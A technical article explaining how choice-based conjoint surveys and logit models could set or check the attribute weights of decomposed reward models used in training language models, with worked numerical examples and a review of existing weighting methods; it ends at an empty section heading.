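# Setting and Auditing Reward Model Weights with Choice-Based Conjoint Surveys

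## What is a decomposed reward model, and who sets its weights now?

Conjoint analysis is a survey method for measuring how much people care about each feature of a thing. Researchers ask people to choose between options that differ in several features at once, such as a cheap slow train and an expensive fast one, and infer from the choices how much weight each feature carried. Marketing, transport, health and political science have used it for decades. Reward models, a much newer tool, score AI answers, and developers use the scores to train another model towards answers people prefer. Some reward models calculate the score as a weighted sum of named properties such as accuracy, length and tone, and somebody has to set the weights. A conjoint survey produces weights of roughly that form, so it could in principle supply them or check the ones a reward model already has. Nobody appears to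 have run the whole procedure yet, from survey to trained model, so the case for it rests partly on AI research and partly on what other fields have learned from their surveys.

### From pairs of answers to a score

To make the training data for a reward model, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a labeller marks the better one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who wants help replying to a professor about a late assignment. One answer drafts an apology and proposes a new deadline, and the other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy. The labeller prefers the apology, and the data set records that choice but not the reasons for it.

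To turn many such picks into scores, developers mostly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a person prefers A at

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the picks in the data set as probable as possible under this formula.

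Reward modeling and economics share their central equation, even if the two fields rarely cite each other. Economists know the Bradley-Terry formula as the logit model. Zeng and colleagues derive it by supposing that a person assigns each answer a utility $r$ plus a random error, and picks the answer with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail), the choice probabilities exactly match the Bradley-Terry formula. Early users of the logit model applied it to how people choose between means of city transport, and it is also the usual model behind a conjoint survey.

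Only score differences between answers to the same prompt affect the predicted choices. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that adding any function of the prompt to $r$ leaves every predicted choice unchanged. An answer that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

Once the reward model fits the pairs, developers freeze it and put it to work. The language model in training writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards high scorers. A penalty holds it near its starting point. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ (the model's probabilities over answers) that maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the distance from the original policy $\pi_0$. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer to it and $r(x,y)$ for that answer's score.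 With the usual measure of distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the ideal solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to another's by about 7.4. Small errors in the reward can therefore cause large changes in behaviour, and no person looks at most of the scores.

### The weighted sum

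Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on this kind of training, lists what one score has to absorb: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, plus the annotator's culture and whatever the labelling interface nudged people towards. A decomposed reward model pulls some of this apart:

$$r = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_k s_k.$$

Each $s_i$ measures one attribute of the answer. The scorer that computes it can be anything from a word counter to a large language model prompted with a question. Each $w_i$ is a reward weight.

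Suppose the prompt is "At what temperature does water boil?" Answer A is "100 °C." Answer B is "100 °C at sea level, but less as you go up. In Denver it's about 95 °C." Three scorers mark accuracy, completeness and brevity from 0 to 4. A gets 4, 2 and 4, while B gets 4, 4 and 1.

With weights of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, A scores 2.0 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 3.3 and B scores 2.0 + 1.4 + 0.15 = 3.55, so B wins. With the same answers and scorers, but weights of 0.2 for completeness and 0.3 for brevity, A scores 2.0 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 3.6 and B scores 2.0 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 3.1, so A wins. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted share of people who prefer B would drop from 56% to 38%.

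The ranking reverses at the point where completeness weighs exactly 1.5 times as much as brevity. The weight on accuracy doesn't affect the ranking because the two answers tie on accuracy. Weights decide a comparison only when each answer is better at something. A weight's effect also depends on the scorer's scale. If brevity were scored out of 100, its weight would have to be 25 times smaller to have the same effect. Doubling all the weights leaves every ranking unchanged but doubles every gap, which has the same effect in training as halving $\beta$. Anyone taking weights from a survey therefore has to set their overall scale as well as their ratios.

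Technically, an ordinary reward model is also a weighted sum. Its last step multiplies about 4,096 unnamed internal numbers by 4,096 coefficients and adds the results, which is the starting point for *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for looking inside reward models. Nadaf also compared how much each internal component contributes to the sum with how much the score changes when that component is swapped out. In two reward models, the rankings did not agree (average rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03). These components were pieces of the network, not named attributes, so the result doesn't directly apply to decomposed reward models, but it is a good reason not to treat a coefficient as a measure of influence without testing it.

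### Where the weights come from now

The obvious way to set the weights is to fit them to people's picks between answers. If the scorers are fixed, the weights are the only unknowns in the Bradley-Terry formula, so they can be estimated by logistic regression on the score differences between winning and losing answers. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, instead fit weights to rankings that a language model made under a written constitution. Weights can also be fitted to outcomes. For coding agents, *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) re-fits a teacher model's proposed weights so that the weighted scores rank attempts in the same order as their outcomes, on the grounds that the teacher can overrate secondary behaviours.

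One set of weights for all prompts may be too crude, because safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when a user wants help with algebra. ArmoRM, an influential reward model, varies its weights by prompt for this reason. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict ratings on 19 objectives. They then added a gating network, a small neural network that takes the prompt as input and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. They fitted the gating network to ten preference data sets with the Bradley-Terry loss, without changing the model that predicts the ratings. ArmoRM reached 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, against 83.6 for a plain Bradley-Terry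 model of the same size.

Scores on most of the 19 objectives rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted enough of the verbosity score from each one to bring the correlation to zero. This adjustment was also a decision about weights, made by the designers themselves.

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) don't define named attributes in advance. To build their Decomposed Reward Models, they take 550,000 pairs of answers and subtract the rejected answer's internal representation from the chosen one's. They then run principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction becomes a scorer, which they name later based on tests. The best of 100 directions got 96% of the humour pairs in a test set right, compared with 69% for a single-score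 model, but it was selected using those same test pairs. To fit a particular user, they compute each direction's loss $L_i$ on a handful of that user's choices and weight the direction in proportion to $e^{-L_i}$.

ENCORE needs no choices to compute its weights. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model rate some 70,000 answer pairs on ten safety rules and noticed that rules with widely scattered ratings were worse at picking out the answer people preferred. On one data set the correlation between a rule's entropy (a measure of scatter) and its accuracy was −0.96. So they give each rule the weight

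$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},$$

where $H_k$ is the entropy of rule $k$ and $\tau$ is 2 by default. A rule with one unit less entropy than another gets about 1.65 times its weight. The formula has an odd corner. A rule that every answer passes has zero entropy and takes the largest weight of all, though it cannot separate any two answers. Ten rules on two related data sets are not much of a test for that.

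Nvidia tuned its reward weights to a benchmark. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had about 1,000 annotators in the United States rate answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three annotators rated each answer, and the team discarded about half of all annotations. Nvidia then trained its models with the reward 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, because these weights best separated chosen from rejected answers on RewardBench. The version for scoring the benchmark itself added 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. Li and colleagues object that this kind of search risks leaking the test into the model. The weights are also hard to read as priorities, since the annotators' helpfulness and correctness ratings correlated at 0.94 and swapping 0.65 and 0.8 would probably change few rankings.

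Much recent work uses rubrics, which are explicit lists of criteria that a judge, usually another language model, checks one at a time. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute the rise of rubrics to frustration with single scores, which come without reasons or any indication of what to fix. A rubric can give faults negative weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which an answer earns the points assigned to each good criterion it meets and each bad one it avoids. The reward is the points earned divided by the total points available.

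The weights are often set by someone's judgment. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and label each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The researchers then gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 by hand. Avoiding a common mistake therefore earns more than including an important fact. That may well be right in medicine, but it was the researchers' decision. They found such fixed sums brittle, and got better results by giving the judge the whole labelled list and asking for one overall grade. In *Focal Reward* (2026), GPT-4o sets the weights, with instructions to make them add up to 1.0 for each question. *MetaRubric* (2026) starts from four classes of severity, then shifts weight during training towards what the model keeps getting wrong.

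OpenAI came closest to asking people what the weights should be when it built HealthBench, its benchmark for medical conversations. Physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, and each is worth between −10 and 10 points. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), GPT-4 decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and every conversation counts equally in the final average, however many criteria it has. Fierce Healthcare reported in *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* that OpenAI presents the benchmark as based on what physician experts say matters most.

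The table sorts these methods by what people contributed.

| System | What fixes the weights | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues | Gating network fitted to preference pairs | Picked between whole answers |
| Decomposed Reward Models, Luo and colleagues | Loss on a user's own choices | Picked between whole answers |
| ENCORE, Li and colleagues | Scatter in a language model's ratings | Nothing that enters the weights |
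| HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues | Search on a benchmark | Rated answers, one attribute at a time |
| Rubrics as Rewards, Gunjal and colleagues | Researchers' numbers for a model's labels | Nothing, apart from the researchers |
| HealthBench | Points on each criterion | Physicians wrote the criteria |

Of these, only HealthBench asks people outside the research team what matters. HelpSteer2 had its thousand annotators judge how correct an answer was, but did not ask them how much correctness should count.

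Part of the explanation is that "weight" means different things in different systems. In HealthBench, the points represent importance. In ENCORE, a weight represents how far one can trust the scorer, and in *MetaRubric* it also reflects what the model still has to learn. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of rubrics, that the points show how much a criterion should count but not how well it distinguishes between the current answers. A survey of the public can provide evidence about importance, but not about whether a scorer works.

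*RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, offers evidence that exact weights matter little, at least when answers that do well on one attribute do well on the rest. It compared weights that a judge model generated for each task with one fixed set for all tasks. The fixed set scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety across three models, and usefulness changed by at most a point. But both kinds of weights were guesses, and neither came from the people the agents would serve. If the public's weights differ a lot from the researchers', as they might on length or caution, the boiling-water example applies.

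### Three ways to get weights from people

The direct way is to ask for an importance rating, say from 0 to 10, of how much accuracy matters in an answer. This is cheap and takes seconds, but a respondent can rate every attribute a nine without giving anything up. HealthBench's points are also importance ratings, but experts assign them instead of the public, and they judge each criterion separately.

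In a conjoint survey, people choose repeatedly between options instead of stating weights directly. The researcher creates the options by picking attributes and the levels each can take (for length, say, 50 words or 200 words) and combining them. *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024) introduces the method and explains that the choices show which attributes people value most. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) used it with people who have a say in programmes that promote physical activity. Each respondent made 12 choices among three hypothetical options described on seven attributes, and one option was always the status quo. The aim was to recover the respondents' "implicit objective functions", which are very nearly the same as sets of reward weights.

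Revealed weights are inferred from people's judgments of answers that a model wrote. People rate the answers or choose among them, and an analyst works out which attributes drove the verdicts. Fitting weights to preference pairs does this when the labels are human. HelpSteer2 also has the necessary data, since its guidelines define helpfulness as an overall quality rating. Helpfulness correlated at 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. These figures may not reflect the annotators' priorities, because they also depend on how much each attribute varied among the answers. In the first HelpSteer data set, the correlation for coherence had been 0.63. Wang and colleagues attributed the drop to better models having written the newer answers, nearly all of which were coherent, so coherence could no longer explain much of the variation in helpfulness.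 The annotators may have cared about it as much as ever. A conjoint designer avoids this problem by deciding in advance how much each attribute varies, but must then show people answers, or descriptions of answers, that no model produced on its own.

"Stated" can mean different things in economics and AI research. Economists call conjoint choices "stated preferences" because the options are hypothetical and respondents don't have to live with what they pick. AI papers often use "stated" for importance ratings, which they contrast with what people choose. Anyone reading both literatures should therefore check whether respondents saw a list of attributes or a set of options.

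## How does a conjoint survey turn choices into weights?

Conjoint analysis takes its name from conjoint measurement, a branch of mathematical psychology. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey worked out when a person's ranking of combinations is enough to place each component on its own numerical scale. Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the idea to marketing in 1971, where researchers asked shoppers to rank or rate whole product descriptions. At about the same time, Daniel McFadden was developing the logit model to explain which of several options a person picks. In 1983 Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth combined these approaches by asking people to choose among the designed options of conjoint analysis and analysing the choices with a logit model. Choice-based conjoint is now the default in commercial research, according to the textbook chapter *Preference Measurement*.

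### From shares of choices to part-worths

In a made-up survey, people choose between two AI answers to a factual question. The answers vary on two attributes, whether they cite sources and whether they are 50 or 200 words long. When two answers differ only in sourcing, 73% of people choose the sourced one. When they differ only in length, 60% choose the longer one.

The analyst supposes that a person's utility for answer A is a sum of part-worths plus a random error:

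$$U_A = \beta_S S_A + \beta_L L_A + \varepsilon_A.$$

$S_A$ is 1 if the answer cites sources and 0 if not, and $L_A$ is 1 if it is long and 0 if it is short. The error $\varepsilon_A$ covers everything else, from the person's mood to a misread sentence. With the Gumbel errors that Zeng and colleagues use to derive the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of choosing A over B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\beta_S (S_A - S_B) + \beta_L (L_A - L_B)]}}.$$

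This is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum in place of the score. If two answers differ only in sourcing, the square bracket reduces to $\beta_S$, so $0.73 = 1/(1 + e^{-\beta_S})$. Solving for $\beta_S$, the part-worth of sourcing, gives $\ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.99$. The same step for length gives $\ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41$.

The two numbers are enough to predict choices that nobody in the survey faced. A short sourced answer scores 0.59 higher than a long unsourced one (0.99 minus 0.41, calculated before rounding), so we'd expect 64% of people to choose it. A long sourced answer scores 1.40 higher than a short unsourced one, so we'd expect 80% to choose it.

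Reward modeling already uses this mathematics, but a conjoint survey adds control over the options. Suppose that in an ordinary data set every sourced answer were also the longer one. About 80% of labellers would choose it, and the analyst would learn only that sources and length are together worth 1.40. A part-worth of 1.40 for sources and zero for length would fit the data exactly as well as the reverse. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), call such attributes "aliased". Their example is an experiment on attitudes to immigration that changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together, so it couldn't show which of them had affected people's attitudes. A conjoint survey varies each attribute independently, so short sourced answers appear as often as long sourced ones.

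Some surveys show three or more options at a time. Write $V_i$ for the sum of the part-worths of option $i$. The logit formula then becomes

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}.$$

If people choose between a short sourced answer, a long unsourced one and a short unsourced one, the formula predicts that 52% will pick the first, 29% the second and 19% the third. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) uses the same formula to train language models on picks from several answers, without first breaking each pick into pairs. A well-known weakness of the formula is that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If a near-identical copy of the short sourced answer is added to a choice between that answer and the long unsourced one, the predicted share for the long one falls from 36% to 22%. In practice, the two copies would mostly take votes from each other. A survey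 that only shows pairs avoids this problem.

### Levels, likelihood and standard errors

Sourcing has two levels, so one variable that is either 0 or 1 covers it. An attribute with more levels needs one such variable for every level but one, and the level left out becomes the baseline, with a part-worth of zero. Hainmueller and colleagues ran a survey about presidential candidates whose ages took six values from 36 to 75. They estimated five age effects, each relative to a 36-year-old. (Some analysts prefer effects coding, in which an attribute's part-worths sum to zero. The differences between levels come out the same.)

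Using separate variables for the lengths lets the part-worths take any shape. If the survey also included 400-word answers, the part-worths might be 0 for 50 words, 0.41 for 200 and 0.10 for 400, because people prefer a moderate amount of detail. A single coefficient per word could not represent the peak at 200 words.

This matters when a developer converts part-worths into reward weights. If the sourcing scorer outputs 0 or 1, its reward weight is 0.99. If the length scorer counts words, 0.41 for 150 extra words comes to 0.0027 per word, assuming every word adds the same amount. If the part-worths peaked at 200 words, no single weight on a word count would work, and the developer would have to rebuild the scorer to output the part-worth of each length.

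In a real survey most pairs differ on several attributes at once, and nobody can read the part-worths off simple shares. A computer searches for the values that make the observed choices most probable. For any candidate set of part-worths $\beta$, the logit formula gives the probability of each choice that people made, and the log-likelihood adds up the logarithms:

$$LL(\beta) = \sum_t \ln P(\text{option chosen in task } t \mid \beta).$$

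Respondents chose the sourced answer in 73 of the 100 sourcing pairs. For these choices, a part-worth of 0.5 gives a log-likelihood of −60.9, and a part-worth of 1.5 gives −60.6. The log-likelihood is highest, at −58.3, when the part-worth is 0.99, which matches the direct calculation.

A sharper peak means a more precise estimate. For one attribute in isolation, the standard error of the weight is $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs and $p$ is the share choosing the favoured level. With 100 pairs of each kind, the 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.44 for sourcing and from 0.01 to 0.81 for length. A thousand pairs of each kind would cut both standard errors to around 0.07. Estimates of ratios are less precise. Sourcing is worth 2.5 times as much as length in this example, but even with a thousand pairs of each kind, the interval for that ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6.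 Since the ranking of two answers depends on ratios of weights, a survey large enough to show that an attribute matters can still be too small to set its weight.

These intervals are also calculated as if every choice were independent, which is unrealistic when each respondent makes several. Someone who picks a sourced answer once will probably do so again, so ten choices from one person provide less information than one choice from each of ten people. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend standard errors that allow for any correlation among one person's choices, or a bootstrap that resamples whole respondents.

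Pooling a person's choices also requires that earlier pairs don't affect later ones. This could easily fail for AI answers. A respondent who has just read a very well-sourced answer may hold the next one to a higher standard. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest comparing estimates from people's first pairs with those from later pairs. They propose a similar check for whether the left-hand option has an advantage.

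### When one attribute changes the value of another

Adding up part-worths assumes that extra length is worth the same with sources as without. Suppose instead that 70% of people choose the longer answer when both answers have sources, but that they split evenly when neither does. Averaged over the two kinds of pair, 60% choose the longer answer, so a model that adds part-worths would give length a value of about 0.41. But length is worth 0.85 in a sourced answer and nothing in an unsourced one. A reward model that used 0.41 for every answer would train a language model to pad its unsourced answers with text that people don't value.

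The remedy is an interaction term, $\beta_{SL} S L$, which applies only when the answer is both sourced and long. Here $\beta_{SL}$ would be 0.85 and the plain length term zero. *Preference Measurement* describes two ways to collect the necessary data. The researcher can merge the attributes into one with four levels (short unsourced, long unsourced, short sourced, long sourced), or enlarge the design to support a separate interaction term. Ten attributes have 45 possible pairwise interactions, and with either method most studies have the resources to test only a few that the researchers suspect beforehand.

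A reward model that is a plain weighted sum of single attributes cannot use an interaction, however well measured, unless someone adds a scorer for the combination.

### Relative importance

Marketing reports often summarise a conjoint study with one percentage per attribute. The analyst takes the range of an attribute's part-worths, from its least liked level to its most liked, and divides it by the sum of the ranges for all attributes:

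$$I_k = \frac{\max \beta_k - \min \beta_k}{\sum_j (\max \beta_j - \min \beta_j)}.$$

Sourcing has a range of 0.99 and length a range of 0.41, so their relative importance is 71% and 29%.

These percentages are positive and sum to one, but they are unsuitable as reward model weights because they depend on which levels the researcher included. If the long answers had been 350 words instead of 200, and people valued every extra word equally, the range for length would double to 0.81 and its importance would rise from 29% to 45%, even with no change in people's preferences. The part-worth per word would stay at 0.0027. *Preference Measurement* describes another artefact, the number-of-levels effect, in which an attribute comes out as more important merely because the researcher split it into more levels.

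An attribute's relative importance therefore applies only to the range of levels used in the survey. It can serve as a reward weight only if the scorer's lowest and highest marks correspond to the worst and best levels in that range.

### Why only the ratios count

A second group of people with exactly the same tastes might answer in a hurry, making their random errors twice as large. Only 62% of them would then choose the sourced answer over the unsourced one, and 55% would choose the longer one. The estimated part-worths would be 0.50 and 0.20, half those of the first group, because of the larger errors. An analyst who saw only these numbers might wrongly conclude that the second group cares half as much about sources.

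The choices cannot separate the two explanations. To make the noise explicit, one can multiply every utility in the logit formula by a scale parameter $\mu$, so that the formula contains $\mu\beta_S$ and $\mu\beta_L$. Bierlaire notes in *Derivation of the logit model* that only these products can be estimated from the data. The textbook chapter *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of the errors as $\pi^2/(6\mu^2)$, so noisier choosers have a smaller $\mu$ and smaller estimated coefficients. Bierlaire also shows that choices become random as $\mu$ approaches zero, however strong people's tastes are, and that as $\mu$ grows without limit, people always choose the option with the higher utility, however small the difference. Software normally sets $\mu$ to 1 by convention, so that value does not measure how consistently people choose.

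Dividing one part-worth by another cancels the scale. Sourcing is worth 2.5 times as much as length in both groups. Economists usually divide by the coefficient on price, which turns a part-worth into an amount of money. Revelt and Train (1999) did this in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, using a survey in which 361 American households chose among hypothetical electricity suppliers. The coefficient averaged −0.21 for each extra year of contract and was −0.88 for each extra cent per kilowatt-hour. So the average household would pay about a quarter of a cent more per kilowatt-hour for a contract one year shorter.

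Tang and Feng note that choices between AI answers likewise identify rewards only up to an added constant and a positive multiplier. A developer can therefore learn from a conjoint survey that sources should count 2.5 times as much as an extra 150 words, but not how large either weight should be.

For the same reason, comparing raw part-worths between countries, age groups or versions of a questionnaire is risky. If older respondents' part-worths are smaller on every attribute by about the same factor, they most likely chose less consistently. If only one part-worth is smaller, their tastes probably differ from those of younger respondents.

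### Average marginal component effects

Political scientists tend to report a different quantity, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced. It is the change in the probability that people choose a profile when one level of an attribute replaces another, averaged over the profile's other attributes and all the attributes of the competing profile.

Suppose all four kinds of answer in the sourcing survey are equally common. Adding sources to an answer raises its chance of being chosen from 50% to 73% against an unsourced rival of the same length, and from 27% to 50% against a sourced one, a gain of 23 points in both cases. When the lengths differ, the gain is 20 or 24 points, depending on the pair. The average over all combinations, 22.6 points, is the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of sourcing. The AMCE of length is 9.0 points.

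The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is easy to estimate if the survey assigns every attribute at random. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) gives the estimate as the difference in means between profiles with one level and profiles with the other. In the example, people choose sourced answers 61.3% of the time they appear and unsourced answers 38.7% of the time, a difference of 22.6 points. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, call this kind of percentage a marginal mean, so the AMCE is the difference between two marginal means. An ordinary linear regression on the 0-or-1 variables gives the same estimate.

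The AMCE's main advantage is that it requires no theory of how people choose. Respondents might weigh every attribute or look only for sources, and the difference in means would still estimate the average effect correctly. The AMCE also works with sparse data. The presidential candidates in Hainmueller and colleagues' survey had eight attributes, which allowed 186,624 profiles, but 311 respondents judged only 1,733 pairs. Almost no profile appeared often enough to estimate its popularity directly, but each level of each attribute appeared hundreds of times.

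The drawback of this simplicity is that an AMCE depends on the mix of profiles in the survey. In the earlier example, people like length only in sourced answers. With the same people and the same tastes, the AMCE of length is about 9 points if half the answers in the survey have sources, about 18 if nine in ten do, and about 2 if one in ten does.

De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (2022), show that changing the mix of profiles an effect is averaged over can reverse a finding. They reanalysed a survey by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 Americans each judged ten pairs of political candidates described on 13 attributes. The original study made every level of an attribute equally likely and found that being female lowered a candidate's chance of being chosen by 1.25 percentage points. With equal probabilities, two-thirds of the Republican profiles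 were neutral on abortion or in favour of abortion rights, compared with 3 of 296 actual Republican members of Congress. When de la Cuesta and colleagues averaged over candidates who resembled real Republican legislators, being female lowered the chance by 2.20 points, but when they averaged over candidates like real Democratic legislators, it raised the chance by 2.64 points.

The mix made little difference for presidential candidates, because gender barely interacted with the other attributes there. It made a large difference for congressional candidates. The equal-probability estimate was close to zero, at −0.09 points, even though women with Republican profiles faced a penalty of 1.98 points and women with Democratic profiles had an advantage of 5.69. Of the political science articles that de la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed, 88% used equal probabilities throughout.

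The better of the two proposed fixes is to decide on a realistic mix of profiles beforehand and draw the survey's profiles from it. If the survey is already done, the analyst can estimate the interactions and reweight them, but the result is less precise. For Republican profiles, reweighting produced an estimate of −2.87 with a 95% interval from −6.39 to 0.63, about three times as wide as the interval from a simulated survey designed around real politicians.

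A further difficulty with AI answers is that training changes the mix. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers with sources and the language model learns to provide them, sourced answers become the norm. In the example above, an AMCE of length measured before training would then be far too low.

Part-worths are better suited than AMCEs to serve as reward weights. Like the logit model, a reward model adds up scores and then turns differences between them into probabilities. An AMCE is already a difference in probabilities, averaged over one set of answers. Using the AMCEs of 22.6 and 9.0 as weights would give nearly the right ratio in the two-attribute example, but may not in other cases. AMCEs are still useful as a check. If the fitted part-worths imply an AMCE for sourcing of 15 points and the raw data give 22.6, the logit model is wrong somewhere, perhaps because it leaves out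 an interaction.

In *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023) defend the AMCE as a measure of public opinion in its own right. They argue that it combines individual preferences in a way that is meaningful in both theory and practice.

### Estimating one person's weights

A 73% share for sourced answers could result from a mild preference that nearly everyone holds or from a deep split among respondents. Train (2010), in *Individual-Level Parameters*, gives the example of anglers choosing where to fish. Some like a site with a campground because they can stay overnight, while others avoid it because of the crowds and noise, so a single coefficient for campgrounds would describe neither group.

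A survey usually collects too few choices from each person to fit a separate logit model for them. Someone who picks the sourced answer in all six of their sourcing pairs, for example, would get an infinite part-worth for sourcing, because no finite value predicts a 100% share. Analysts therefore estimate how tastes vary across the whole sample and use that to interpret each person's choices.

Latent class models assume that respondents fall into a small number of groups, each with its own part-worths. Suppose 60% of respondents choose the sourced answer 95% of the time, a part-worth of 2.94. The other 40% find citations distracting and choose the sourced answer only 40% of the time, a part-worth of −0.41. The overall share is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.73, the same as if everybody had a part-worth of 0.99. If each person made only one choice, nobody could tell the two samples apart. Repeated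 choices reveal the groups, because some people pick the sourced answer almost every time and others pick it less than half the time.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a person belongs to each group. Someone who picks a sourced answer once has a probability of 0.57/0.73, or 78%, of belonging to the first group. Three sourced picks raise this to 95%. If the person had instead made a single unsourced pick, it would be 11%. Averaging the two part-worths, weighted by these probabilities, gives an individual estimate, which is 2.21 after one sourced pick and 2.79 after three. In practice the computer also has to estimate the groups' sizes and part-worths, by maximising the likelihood of everyone's sequence of choices. The analyst decides how many groups there are. One group can have a part-worth of zero, to represent people who ignore the attribute.

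The pooled estimate in the example also differs from the average of people's part-worths. The average is 0.6 × 2.94 − 0.4 × 0.41 = 1.60, while pooling everyone's choices gives 0.99. A logit model that assumes identical tastes treats disagreement between people as noise, and noise shrinks coefficients. If people disagree more about one attribute than another, pooling also distorts the ratio between the two coefficients. A developer who wants the average person's weights therefore has to model the differences between people, even if the reward model will have only one set of weights. Whether a reward should use the average at all is a separate question.

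Mixed logit replaces the groups with a continuous spread of tastes, often a bell curve for each part-worth. Write $\theta$ for the means and spreads of these curves, $g(\beta \mid \theta)$ for the resulting distribution of tastes, and $P(y \mid \beta)$ for the probability that a person with part-worths $\beta$ makes the sequence of choices $y$. The model averages that probability over everyone the person might be:

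$$P(y \mid \theta) = \int P(y \mid \beta)\, g(\beta \mid \theta)\, d\beta.$$

The integral usually has no exact solution, so the computer draws many values of $\beta$ from the distribution and averages the results. It adjusts $\theta$ until the whole sample's choices are as probable as possible. Bayes' rule then narrows the population's distribution down to one person's:

$$h(\beta \mid y, \theta) = \frac{P(y \mid \beta)\, g(\beta \mid \theta)}{P(y \mid \theta)}.$$

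Hierarchical Bayes, which *Preference Measurement* describes as the engine of commercial choice-based conjoint, uses nearly the same model but estimates each person's part-worths and the population's means and spreads together. A typical algorithm starts with a guess at the means and spreads. It draws part-worths for each person that are plausible given that guess and the person's choices, then draws new population values that are plausible given everyone's part-worths. Repeating this cycle thousands of times produces a range of plausible part-worths for each person.

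With any of these methods, an individual estimate is a compromise between that person's choices and the group's tastes. To measure the pull towards the group, Revelt and Train simulated 50 data sets of 300 customers whose true tastes they knew. Each task offered three options. The part-worths of interest had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The first three columns of the table give their results. The last column follows from the second and shows roughly what estimate to expect for a person whose true part-worth is 2.

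| Choices per person | Spread of estimates, as a share of the true spread | Average error | Typical estimate when the truth is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 41% | 0.72 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.45 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 89% | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 95% | 0.24 | 1.9 |

After one choice, the estimate for this person is still close to the group mean. After ten choices, a realistic number for a survey, about a third of the person's distance from the mean is still missing. Revelt and Train caution that the spread of the estimates makes the method look more accurate than it is, because some estimates move away from the true value. The average error falls more slowly, by only a tenth after the first choice. The simulation also favored the method by using the true population values, which a real study has to estimate.

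In the electricity survey, each household chose 8 to 12 times among four suppliers. Revelt and Train set aside each household's last choice and used the model to predict it. Using only the population's distribution of tastes, the model gave the supplier the household actually chose an average probability of 0.35. When the model also used the household's earlier choices, the average rose to 0.50. The prediction improved for 260 of the 361 households, typically by 0.25, and got worse for the other 101, typically by 0.11.

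The individual estimates also identified people whom the average would have misrepresented. Most households disliked long contracts, but the first customer in the data wanted one. That customer's estimated coefficient was 0.20 per year, compared with an average of −0.21.

The pull towards the mean is sensible when the aim is to keep the average error low, but it makes people with unusual tastes look more like everyone else while barely changing the estimates for people with typical tastes. In the sample split over citations, a bell curve centred near 1.60 would fit badly to begin with, and someone who disliked citations and had made only two or three choices could easily get a positive part-worth for sources. A developer who used a short questionnaire to set personal reward weights would make the largest errors for users with unusual tastes, who most need weights of their own.

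## What would a conjoint survey of AI answers look like?

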